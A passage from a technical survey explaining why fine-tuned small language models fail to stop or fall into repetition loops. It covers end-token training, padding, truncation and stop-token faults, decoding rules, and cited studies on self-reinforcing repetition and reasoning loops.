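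A simpler remedy was to mix the two kinds of data. Trained on one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from large and small teachers in the same one-to-four ratio gave 45.8. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 also did best with mixtures, scoring 35.1 and 34.7.

A teacher can also be too weak. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions from Qwen3 teachers with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they quadrupled the number of updates, the best average score rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher but fell from 21.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one.

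### Examples the model fails to learn

Even with well-chosen data and settings, a model may not learn everything in its training set. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned models until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on their training examples. To make marking consistent, they turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option. They counted an example as unlearned if the model picked the correct option in fewer than 20% of its attempts, which means never if there are five attempts.

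On average across ten datasets, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned. This is consistent with the perfect token accuracy in the repetition experiment, because a model can learn to predict each word of an answer from the words before it and still fail to identify the answer among plausible alternatives.

Xue and colleagues identify five causes and tested a remedy for each:

- The base model lacks background knowledge that the example depends on. Further pre-training on relevant documents raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9 to 14 percentage points, while extra epochs of fine-tuning barely helped.
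- The example contradicts something the base model confidently gets wrong. Further pre-training on reliable sources brought gains of about 2 to 3 points.
- Two examples contradict each other. Removing the wrong ones and keeping other conflicting pairs out of the same batch gained about 3 points.
- Later data overwrites what the model learned earlier. Shuffling the dataset and bringing back neglected examples gained a little over 1 point.
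- The model has too little practice with a rare or complicated pattern. More epochs, with a check on held-out data, gained about 2 points.

The large difference between the first remedy and the others suggests that missing knowledge is the hardest problem to fix with fine-tuning alone. The comparison is not quite even, because further pre-training gave the model new documents about the things it had got wrong, and the researchers used different tests for different causes. The reported results are for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Smaller models usually know less, so the share of examples they can't learn may be higher.

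## Learning when to stop

A language model stops answering when the decoding rule picks the end token, which is a candidate at every step, along with every other token in the vocabulary. The model has to learn where the end token belongs from the same examples, and through the same loss, as every other token.

### One target in 201

A 200-token answer has 201 targets, and only the last is the end token. A thousand such answers give the model 1,000 lessons in stopping and 200,000 in continuing. The imbalance sounds worse than it is. A model gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. At each position, SFT pushes the end token's score up or down in proportion to

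$$[\,y_t = \text{end}\,] - p(\text{end} \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the target is the end token and 0 if it is anything else. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.05 at the end of the answer and 0.001 at each of the other 200 positions. The one lesson in stopping pushes the score up by 0.95, and the 200 others push it down by 0.2 in total. The downward pushes get weaker as the probability falls, so they don't drown out the upward one. But if the lesson in stopping is missing, every remaining push is downward.

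The model has to learn which full stop is the last. In *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) give the example of two training texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The end token should be reasonably likely after "boy", but its probability should drop sharply if the text continues. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles, they found this pattern. The end token's probability rose after full stops and in other places where the text could have ended, then fell again.

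The model also learns what kind of ending the end token marks. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this deliberately, with training examples that contain an answer followed by a critique. The end token comes right after the critique only if the critique confirms the answer. Otherwise the example continues with a revision, so the training favours stopping only after a confirmed answer.

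### When the end token comes second

The termination rate under greedy decoding can jump when the model has barely changed. Suppose that wherever an answer could reasonably end, a model gives a newline a probability of 0.45, the end token 0.40 and everything else 0.15. Greedy decoding always picks the newline, so it never stops at these points. Ordinary sampling stops 40% of the time at each one, so it has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of running past five of them. If a little more training lowers the newline's probability to 0.42 and raises the end token's to 0.43, greedy decoding stops at the first of these points.

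Two other common rules still sample, but from fewer tokens. Top-*k* sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. In the example, top-2 sampling keeps the newline and the end token, and stops 47% of the time at each point. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.4 keeps only the newline, whose probability of 0.45 exceeds the threshold, so it behaves like greedy decoding.

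Choi and colleagues measured how much this matters for their fine-tuned GPT-2. They gave it the first ten tokens of a text and counted the outputs that had not ended after 1,000 tokens, averaging over ten training runs. The table also includes beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones.

| Decoding rule | Outputs still running after 1,000 tokens (%) |
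|---|---|
| Greedy | 27 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 25 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.4 | 14 |
| Beam search, 2 texts | 5 |
| Beam search, 4 texts | 3 |
| Top-2 | 0 |
| Top-4 | 0 |

When decoding could choose only between the two most likely tokens at each step, nearly all outputs ended, so the end token must have ranked in the top two at some point in each of those outputs. The model had learned a good deal about stopping that didn't show under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

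More examples don't necessarily teach a model when to stop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on about 875,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by an end token. With greedy decoding, 37.9% of the outputs still reached the 500-token limit. This may be partly because where a Wikipedia paragraph ends is largely up to its writer, so the end token is seldom the most likely next token at any given point. The end of an answer to a short factual question should be easier to predict.

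### What the theory of endless decoding proves

Transformers, the kind of network behind all the language models discussed so far, are certain to stop eventually under ordinary sampling, even with no length limit. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove this in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. The values a transformer computes stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so the end token's probability can't fall below some positive minimum ξ. The chance of still running after *n* tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

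Other networks may have no such minimum. Du and colleagues construct a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, in which the end token's probability after *t* tokens is 1/(e^*t* + 1). This probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. It never reaches zero, but falls so fast that the network generates text forever about 30% of the time.

The result for transformers is of little practical use, because the minimum probability of the end token can be tiny. If that probability were 0.0001 at every step, the model would still be generating text after 1,000 tokens about 90% of the time.

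The guarantee also depends on ordinary sampling. Welleck and colleagues prove that it can fail under greedy decoding, beam search, top-*k* sampling and nucleus sampling. Their example is a recurrent network that always ranks the end token last. Ordinary sampling from this network eventually ends, but if a decoding rule excludes even just the lowest-ranked token, the generated text never ends.

This existence proof shows that a model that stops under ordinary sampling isn't guaranteed to stop under the other decoding rules, but it doesn't establish how often trained models fail to stop. In experiments, greedy decoding left 12.4% of outputs from one type of small recurrent network unfinished after 1,500 tokens, and 1.5% from another type. Ordinary sampling left none unfinished.

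Both groups also tried to build stopping into the model. Welleck and colleagues changed GPT-2 so that the end token's probability could only rise as the text got longer. Every output then ended within 500 tokens, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. This is the problem from the "I am a boy" example. The model can no longer lower the end token's probability after passing a possible ending.

Choi and colleagues let the end token's probability fall again, but not below a minimum of 1 − (1 − ε)^*t* after *t* tokens. With ε at 0.00001, perplexity was as good as before. At that setting, though, the minimum takes about 69,000 tokens to reach 50%, far more than GPT-2's limit of 1,024. Greedy decoding still left 23% of outputs unfinished after 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the unmodified model. Raising ε to 0.0005 cut this to 7% but made perplexity slightly worse. The end-token rule that Hewitt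 and colleagues wrote by hand for Llama-2-7B is similar but takes effect within a couple of hundred tokens.

### Padding that hides the end token

All of this assumes that the model was trained to produce an end token after each answer. Several common faults prevent this, even when every answer in the dataset has one.

The best-known problem involves padding. A training program usually handles several examples at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Padding doesn't count toward the loss. Some tokenizers have no padding token, in which case Hugging Face's trainer uses the end token by default.

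Suppose "It is blue." is followed by one real end token and three more used as padding, all with the same number. A program that finds padding by searching for that number will mask all four, so the model isn't trained to predict the real one. A program that goes by position will mask only the last three. Using one token for both purposes is therefore risky, though not always harmful. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for the library that contains the trainer, told users to keep the two tokens different because the model might otherwise fail to predict end tokens properly.

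The blogger Clay describes a typical case in *Mistral Cannot Generate eos_token After SFTTrainer Fine-tuning*. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter chat model no longer produced its end token in any test. Clay blames left padding, which put a long row of end tokens before the text, and recommends a separate padding token. Masking seems at least as likely a cause, since a program that identifies padding by its token number would also have masked the real end token, whichever side the padding was on.

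A controlled experiment can settle the cause where a report like this can't. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) trained a model on another 200 billion tokens of text. The end tokens were in the right places, but the training program left them out of the loss. Scores rose on fifteen benchmarks and fell on one, BBH, from 47.3 to 25.1. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks that mostly require an exactly matching answer.

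After the extra training, the model's extracted answer began with the correct one on 69% of the 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, up from 50% before. But in 63% of those cases the model kept writing after the correct answer, and the scorer rejected nearly all of these responses. About 60% of the unwanted continuations started with the marker that opened a new web page in the training data.

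Li, Yuan and Xu then repeated the training with the same data and settings, except that the end token now counted toward the loss. The share of correct answers with extra text fell from 62.66% to 0.31%, and the BBH score rose to 66.4. The share of outputs that began with the correct answer stayed at 69%.

The experiment used continued pre-training, with far more text than any small dataset contains. It also compared versions of the same size, so it can't show whether the effect would be worse in a small model. But the mechanism should also apply to SFT because the loss is the same.

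### Answers cut off before the end

Truncation removes the end token more directly. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, counting the prompt, so longer examples lose their end token.

In a dataset like LIMA, truncation would remove the endings of many long wikiHow articles, including their end tokens. Each truncated example would still train the model to continue at up to a thousand token positions. The short answers would keep their end tokens, so the model would probably stop after a brief reply but run on after a long one. An average termination rate could hide this if most of the test questions are short.

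Packing, which joins several examples into one long sequence to save computing time, can cause a related problem. Of the trainer's three packing methods, the default cuts off whatever doesn't fit, as before. The other two can split an example across two sequences. This keeps the end token, but the model may have to predict it without seeing the question or the start of the answer.

### An end-of-turn token the model doesn't know

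Many chat templates end each turn with a special token that the base model has never seen. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies a template from one model to another. The function adds any missing tokens, enlarges the model's embedding table (which has one row of numbers per token) to fit them, and updates the end token to match the new template.

The output layer also has a row for each token. In the simplest form, the score of token *v* is

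$$s_v = u_v \cdot h$$

where *u*_v is the token's row and *h* is the model's internal summary of the text so far. A new token's row starts with no training behind it. Full fine-tuning adjusts the row along with everything else. With LoRA, unless the user also selects these layers for training, the row keeps its starting values. The model can then raise the token's score only indirectly, by changing *h*, and a thousand lessons in stopping may not be enough for that.

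A model that doesn't predict the end-of-turn token will continue with whatever usually comes next. In a chat, it often invents a user turn, with a label such as "user" and a new question, and then answers the question. The same thing can happen if the loss covers the user's turns.

### Software that waits for a different token

A model that has learned when to stop can also produce endless text if its end token is not on the software's list of stop tokens. The software adds each token from the model to the text, then checks whether the token is on this list. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a page of software documentation, explains that Hugging Face's generation function takes the list from the model's generation settings. Changing the tokenizer's own end token has no effect on when generation stops.

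Official chat models often list several stop tokens. The Llama 3 chat models have three, for example, and the Qwen 3 chat models have two. A base model may list only one, so someone who adds a chat template to it also needs to add the template's end-of-turn token to the list.

The question-and-answer post *Repetitive generation on instruction tuning for raw language model* describes a model that kept generating after it had answered. The user fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 base model for five epochs to pick out names in Persian text, using the official chat model's template. The fine-tuned model gave the correct answer, then the word "model" on its own line, then the same answer again, and repeated this pattern almost to the length limit. The base model's settings listed only token 1 as a stop token, while the chat model's also listed token 106, which marks the end of a turn.

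The stray word "model" is the label that opens the model's turn in Gemma's template. The fine-tuned model had probably produced the end-of-turn token after every answer, but the software hid the token and kept generating text. A dataset of single questions and answers has no examples of what should follow that token, so it isn't surprising that the model began another turn of its own.

In another forum thread, *Dataset used for fine-tuning banghua/Qwen3-0.6B-SFT*, a user of the 600-million-parameter Qwen 3 reported a very similar problem. The model answered in one sentence, produced a closing reasoning tag without an opening one, and then repeated the sentence at least six times. The similarity suggests a problem with the stop settings, but nobody in the thread checked them, and the stray tag could also have come from the training template.

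### Empty and very short answers

Some fine-tuned models stop too early. In the Hugging Face forum post *TRL - Fine tuned small model (facebook350m) yields many empty inferences*, a user trained the 350-million-parameter OPT on about 4,500 examples to rephrase students' questions, using the earlier conversation as context. With greedy decoding, almost 30% of the outputs were empty. When the user removed the earlier conversation from the examples, the share fell below 10%.

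The thread doesn't establish why, but the printed examples suggest two possible causes. Many answers were exact copies of the question, with no separator between them. The model therefore saw the same text twice in a row and had to begin the answer after the first copy and produce the end token after the second. If it mistook the first copy for the second, it would stop at once. Truncation may have made things worse. The user estimated allowing about 1,500 tokens of earlier conversation but left the trainer's limit at 1,024, so the longest examples would have lost their answers entirely.

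Models can also stop too early because they learned to associate stopping with a certain length. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained small networks with and without end tokens, then tested them on longer sequences. One task was to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. The networks trained on lists of up to 22 actions and had to produce longer ones.

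A transformer trained with end tokens got none of the longer lists right when it could stop by itself. With the end token blocked and the output cut at the correct place, it got 53% right, so much of the failure came from stopping too early. A transformer trained without end tokens got 58% under the same conditions. The difference was much larger for a recurrent network, which got 18% when trained with end tokens and 61% when trained without them. Its internal values suggested that once it gave a high probability to ending, it got stuck in that state even when forced to continue.

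These results are only experimental, and they come from networks with no pre-training. In German-to-English translation, Newman and colleagues found no consistent benefit from leaving out the end token. They suggest that ordinary sentences contain other signs of length. Still, the results are a reason to include some long answers in a small dataset if the finished model will have to write them.

Too many end tokens can also do harm, at least in a different kind of model. *BackPlay* (2026) describes fine-tuning LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The usual recipe pads every example to 1,024 tokens with end tokens and counts them in the loss. A 200-token example would contribute up to 824 of them, and the model learned to end its answers too soon. Counting only the first 16 end tokens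 solved the problem. Ordinary language models should be less vulnerable because they predict each padding token from text that already contains an end token, which teaches them little about when to produce the first one.

### A half-billion-parameter model that wouldn't finish

Preference training might help a model learn when to stop because it evaluates whole answers. A student project at Stanford tested this in 2025 with the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5. The student first fine-tuned the base model for up to ten epochs on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. When asked about buying a house in Lisbon or London, the fine-tuned model greeted the user and then repeated "Confidence: 95%" until the output was cut off.

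The student blamed a bias toward long answers and tried three remedies. The first added a penalty to the SFT loss whenever a sampled answer was longer than the reference answer. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The third, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sampled four answers to each prompt and favoured those that a 70-billion-parameter reward model rated above the rest. The same reward model judged the final comparison.

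| Training | Win rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| SFT | 43.8 | 21.3 |
| SFT with length penalty | 54.9 | 20.7 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 18.9 |
| GRPO | 61.1 | 18.4 |

In the Lisbon example, the models trained with DPO and GRPO compared the two cities and then stopped. This would fit Welleck and colleagues' suggestion that models might learn to stop more reliably if they were trained partly on text they had generated. GRPO does this, whereas SFT doesn't train the model on its own run-on answers.

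But the project is weak evidence for that. It reports no termination rates, and each result comes from a single run. GRPO's score is hard to compare with the others because the same judge also guided GRPO's training. The student says the win rates are against Qwen's official chat model, but the untrained model scored exactly 50%, which is what a model would get against itself, so it is unclear which model was the baseline.

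The effect of the length penalty is also unclear. The length of a sampled answer is a count, so ordinary training can't reduce it directly. The student introduced stricter early stopping after the first SFT runs, so less overfitting could explain the improvement.

### Telling a formatting fault from a failure to learn

The quickest check is to print one example exactly as the training program prepared it, with its token numbers and targets. The last target should be the number of the end token, or of the end-of-turn token if the template has one. If it is −100, the mask has excluded that token from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to stop from this example. If it is an ordinary word, truncation has probably cut off the end. Counting the examples that exceed the length limit is also useful, since the printed one may be too short to be truncated.

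The next step is to print the model's raw output with special tokens visible. An end token in the middle of the text means that the model produced the token correctly but the software didn't stop generating there.

If both checks pass, the end token's probability is more informative than the model's output. To measure it, the user gives the model a held-out question with its complete reference answer and records the probability of the end token after the last word. Fifty or so examples take little time. The ranges below are rough guides.

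| End token after complete reference answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | The lesson is missing, or the token's row in the output layer is untrained |
| Substantial, but often in second place | The model has partly learned to stop, and greedy decoding hides it |
| Usually in first place, but the model's own answers run on | Its own text seldom reaches a proper ending, for example because it has fallen into a loop |

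In the second case, many more answers should end with sampling than with greedy decoding. Further training may help, as extra passes through the data did for Kopiczko and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

Another test is to train the model on ten short examples until the loss is almost zero, then prompt it with the same ten questions using greedy decoding. If it reproduces the answers word for word but doesn't stop after them, there is almost certainly a formatting fault, because the model should have memorized the endings too.

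Correct formatting doesn't rule out repetition. In the forum post *Repetitive Answers From Fine-Tuned LLM*, a user describes training the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Turkish instructions for one epoch with LoRA. The code ended every answer with an end token the base model already knew and used a different token for padding, but the model still sometimes repeated itself.

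## Why fine-tuned small models repeat themselves

When a formatting fault can't explain a model's loops, research on repetition points to three causes that usually act together. First, when no continuation is clearly likely, the model often assigns the highest probability to text it has already written. Second, each repetition makes another more likely. Third, greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model repeats itself even when repetition is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

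### What greedy decoding contributes

Base models repeated themselves long before anyone fine-tuned them into assistants. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

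| Decoding rule | Repetitive texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66 | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 28.94 | 1.48 |
| Top-40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86 | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66 | 10.25 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.13 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.22 | 22.73 |
| Human-written text | 0.28 | 12.38 |

Perplexity here measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2 itself. The model typically gave each token of its greedy text a probability of about 67%, compared with about 8% for tokens in human-written text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid saying what a reader could easily predict. Always choosing the most probable word therefore produces text unlike human writing and, in this model, usually causes a loop.

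Sampling at temperature 0.9 removed nearly all the repetition. Ordinary sampling, however, produced text that was much less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. One continuation about stranded whales included a made-up animal called the "umidauda".

Greedy decoding can only produce a loop if the model ranks the repeated token first, so something else must explain the ranking.

### Repetition as a fallback

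In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately made models uncertain. They wrote 95 questions whose answers are short lists, then asked for more items than exist. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, so the model has no correct way to continue after the fifth. The researchers used greedy decoding and marked each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier one.

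The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison, because all eight sizes had the same pre-training data. The smaller ones mostly repeated items they had already listed. The larger ones gave more correct items but also more invented ones. When the prompt didn't ask for a specific number of items, the larger models produced about two-fifths fewer repeats than the smaller ones, but more than twice as many invented items.

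Ivgi and colleagues then took 100 other list questions and replaced the subjects with made-up names, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. These questions have no correct answer, but none of the models declined to answer. Invented items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, while the share of repeats fell.

Longer pre-training had a similar effect to larger model size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mainly repeated itself, and later checkpoints repeated less and invented more facts. Instruction tuning also shifted models from repetition toward invention. The researchers describe an order of fallbacks, from exact repetition to degenerate text and then to invented facts. Degenerate text follows a pattern with small changes, like a list of nearly identical web addresses.

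Ordinary instruction tuning therefore generally seems to reduce repetition, and a fine-tuned small model may repeat itself mainly because it is small. But fine-tuning can also increase repetition, as it did in Yuankai Li's GPT-2 small, which began repeating stock sentences after long training. Less repetition is not always an improvement, because the model may invent facts instead, and a reader may not notice those as easily as a loop.

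Within a single answer, the order is usually reversed. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Ordinary prose declines in a similar way. The researchers had models write biographies of little-known people and divided the number of distinct tokens by the total number of tokens. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8 on this measure, while the weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

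One reason to be cautious with datasets like LIMA is that they contain many long how-to articles. A small model that learns to write answers of that length has to keep generating text long after it has run out of relevant content.

### An easy step back and a hard step forward

Models also loop when a correct next step exists but is hard to learn. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models on the 60 problems from two years of AIME. They counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

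With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, while its 32-billion-parameter teacher, QwQ, looped in 4%. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues argue that most of the student's loops come from errors in what it learned. The student also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

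They show how such an error can arise with a simple proposition. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher goes back and restates a fact with probability *p*, and otherwise takes the right next step. Going back is easy to imitate. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of *n* possible steps the problem calls for. If each of them is right equally often, the student gets the lowest training loss by matching their overall frequencies:

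$$q(\text{go back}) = p, \qquad q(\text{each possible next step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The table shows what happens when *p* is 0.3.

| Steps the student can't tell apart | Probability of each | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | A step forward |
| 2 | 0.35 | A step forward |
| 3 | 0.23 | Going back |
| 5 | 0.14 | Going back |

The teacher is more likely to move forward than back, and so is the student, which gives moving forward a total probability of 70%. But the student splits that 70% among several options. If there are three equally likely ones, each gets about 23%, so going back, at 30%, is the most probable single step. If the student then returns to the same point with the same probabilities, greedy decoding selects the backward step again.

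Raising the sampling temperature reduces looping only gradually. With five options, the student goes back 81% of the time at temperature 0.25, 48% at temperature 0.5 and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 1 it usually moves forward, but four out of five of those steps are wrong, so a higher temperature gets the student out of the loop without helping it choose the right step.

To test the idea, the researchers trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on paths through small graphs. In each graph, a starting point connects to a centre, and five branches lead outward from there. The goal is at the end of one branch, so the hard part is choosing the right branch at the centre. At each step, the training paths moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3.

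With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the centre of the graph. It reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. On graphs with shorter branches, where the right choice was easier to learn, the model almost never looped.

In another version, the training paths sometimes went down a wrong branch before returning to the start. At temperature 1, a model trained on these paths reached the goal about 72% of the time, but its paths averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

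These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, the program did not mask the padding tokens, so the researchers retrained the affected models. Their main conclusions stayed the same.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also get stuck when nothing is hard to learn. In a second experiment, Pipis and colleagues built each training path by picking one of the five branches at random and following it to the end. If it was the wrong branch, they returned to the start and picked again. A model that learned perfectly from these paths would give each branch a probability of 0.2.

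The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted. If it slightly preferred a branch on one visit to the centre, it usually still preferred that branch on the next. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, and the model visited its most-used branch almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of attempts. At every higher temperature tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time, with paths about as short as the ideal.

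The model's second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks that branch, so the model cannot only be copying its earlier choices, and the errors must lie partly in what it learned.

The researchers solved the problem by making the training paths slightly less likely to revisit a branch. Greedy decoding then reached the goal every time without repeating a branch. This suggests that a dataset of worked solutions should include examples in which a failed attempt leads to a different approach.

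The behavior in the two experiments resembles loops in real models. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word and made no progress. On another, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Given the text that led up to the first of these loops, QwQ continued without getting stuck. Still, a graph with five branches is far simpler than a mathematics problem, and the researchers note that several causes probably act at once in real models.

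### Why each repeat makes the next more likely

Once a model has repeated a phrase, the repetition may continue regardless of the original uncertainty. Holtzman and colleagues found that for most of the phrases they tried, including random ones, GPT-2 gave the phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in every repetition. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further repeats raised the average probability almost steadily until it levelled off.

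The effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. This adds to the risk of greedy decoding, which tends to produce the sentences that are easiest to repeat. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raises the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

A small rise in the probability of each token can make a loop much more likely to continue. The chance that a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the chance of ten more copies is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At 0.99 per token it is 37%, and at 0.999 it is 90%.

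Models probably learn to copy because copying is usually a good guess. Names and set phrases recur throughout real documents, although complete sentences almost never occur twice in a row. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that a model of the same design copied too often. Its top prediction appeared among the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. They attribute this to the training loss, which rewards good average predictions but depends little on which token ranks first.

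The training text also affects repetition. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and repetition in output. They greatly reduced repetition in the output by limiting models' attention to repeated words during training.

Very little repetitive data may be enough to make a model repeat itself. In one graph experiment, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training path in a thousand with a path that only went back and forth. This barely changed the model's behaviour at first, but once the model had started looping, the probability of going back climbed toward 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Answers with long repeated passages are therefore worth removing from a small dataset, even if there are only a few.

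### Circular reasoning

In models that write out their reasoning, ideas often begin to repeat before words do. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 700 problems that require long calculations or many dependent steps, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. It distinguished loops of digits from loops of whole statements.

Loops of digits were common in all kinds of models, but loops of statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 fell into statement loops on 45% of the problems, compared with under 1% for an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size. Their rates of digit loops were similar, at 17% and 19%. Reasoning data therefore seems to add a new way of looping, probably because it contains many examples of checking, doubting and starting again.

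The researchers traced how repetition develops inside two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They grouped sentences by the model's internal values and found that the reasoning often began to cycle through the same groups while the wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent. Then the text itself began to repeat, and the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

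Duan and colleagues link persistent loops to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Their models attended mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text is repetitive, most of what the model draws on favors another repeat. This fits the self-reinforcement results, but the researchers observed the attention pattern without changing it, so they haven't shown that it causes the loops.

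Their warning system monitors a model's internal values for signs of an approaching statement loop. Across eight models, it caught between 64% and 76% of loops, typically about 40 sentences or more before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers, so stopping at every alarm would cut off many good answers.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. Duan and colleagues' data partly agree with the second finding. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the total loop rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3 family it stays near 30% from 8 to 32 billion. Duan and colleagues tested no model below 7 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about small models.

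### A thousand long solutions

A small model can learn this kind of looping from just 1,000 examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested published Qwen2.5 models trained with SFT on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. One version of the dataset had fairly short reasoning from Google's Gemini, and the other had much longer reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

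The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify wrong answers that were excessively long and repetitive. On a mathematics test, over 60% of the wrong answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the longer reasoning were of this kind. The rate was lower for larger models and for models trained on the shorter reasoning. One answer contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times.

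The 60% is a share of the wrong answers, not of all problems. It is unclear how many of these problems the model would have solved if it hadn't looped. The longer reasoning also came from a different teacher, so the datasets being compared may differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate the length of the reasoning in its examples, even on questions that need less. They also found that when a looping model had finished one copy of a passage and was about to begin another, the end token was among the five most probable next tokens in 87.5% of cases. The model had partly learned that it could stop there, but another repeat was more probable.

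Raising the end token's probability during decoding shortened answers by up to half while keeping accuracy about the same. This is a simple remedy when the model has already reached an answer, but ending a loop early doesn't help a model that hasn't found one.

### When sampling can't get out

Nucleus sampling can keep a model in a loop by removing every token that would break it. With a threshold of 0.9, once the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only token left to choose from. Without this cutoff, sampling should eventually break any loop, since every alternative keeps some probability.

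Chen and Wang (2026) call this a lock in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. They gave eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the model, half of the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions. During the last ten repetitions they measured, 71% to 100% of all the texts were locked.

The researchers wrote these loops themselves, so the percentages don't show how often the models start one. To measure that, they let models write freely with their developers' recommended settings. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 looped in 21% of outputs when asked for structured text, such as tables, logs or JSON data, but in none when asked for prose. Structured text repeats the same labels and punctuation by design, and this repetition can develop into a loop.

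Removing the nucleus threshold didn't help much. At temperature 0.6, the small Qwen3 still looped until the length limit in 53 of 360 structured outputs, compared with 59 under the recommended settings. The model could now sample tokens that would end the loop, but their probability was so low that it reached the length limit first. At temperature 1, the number of looping outputs fell to 24.

### What decoding remedies cost

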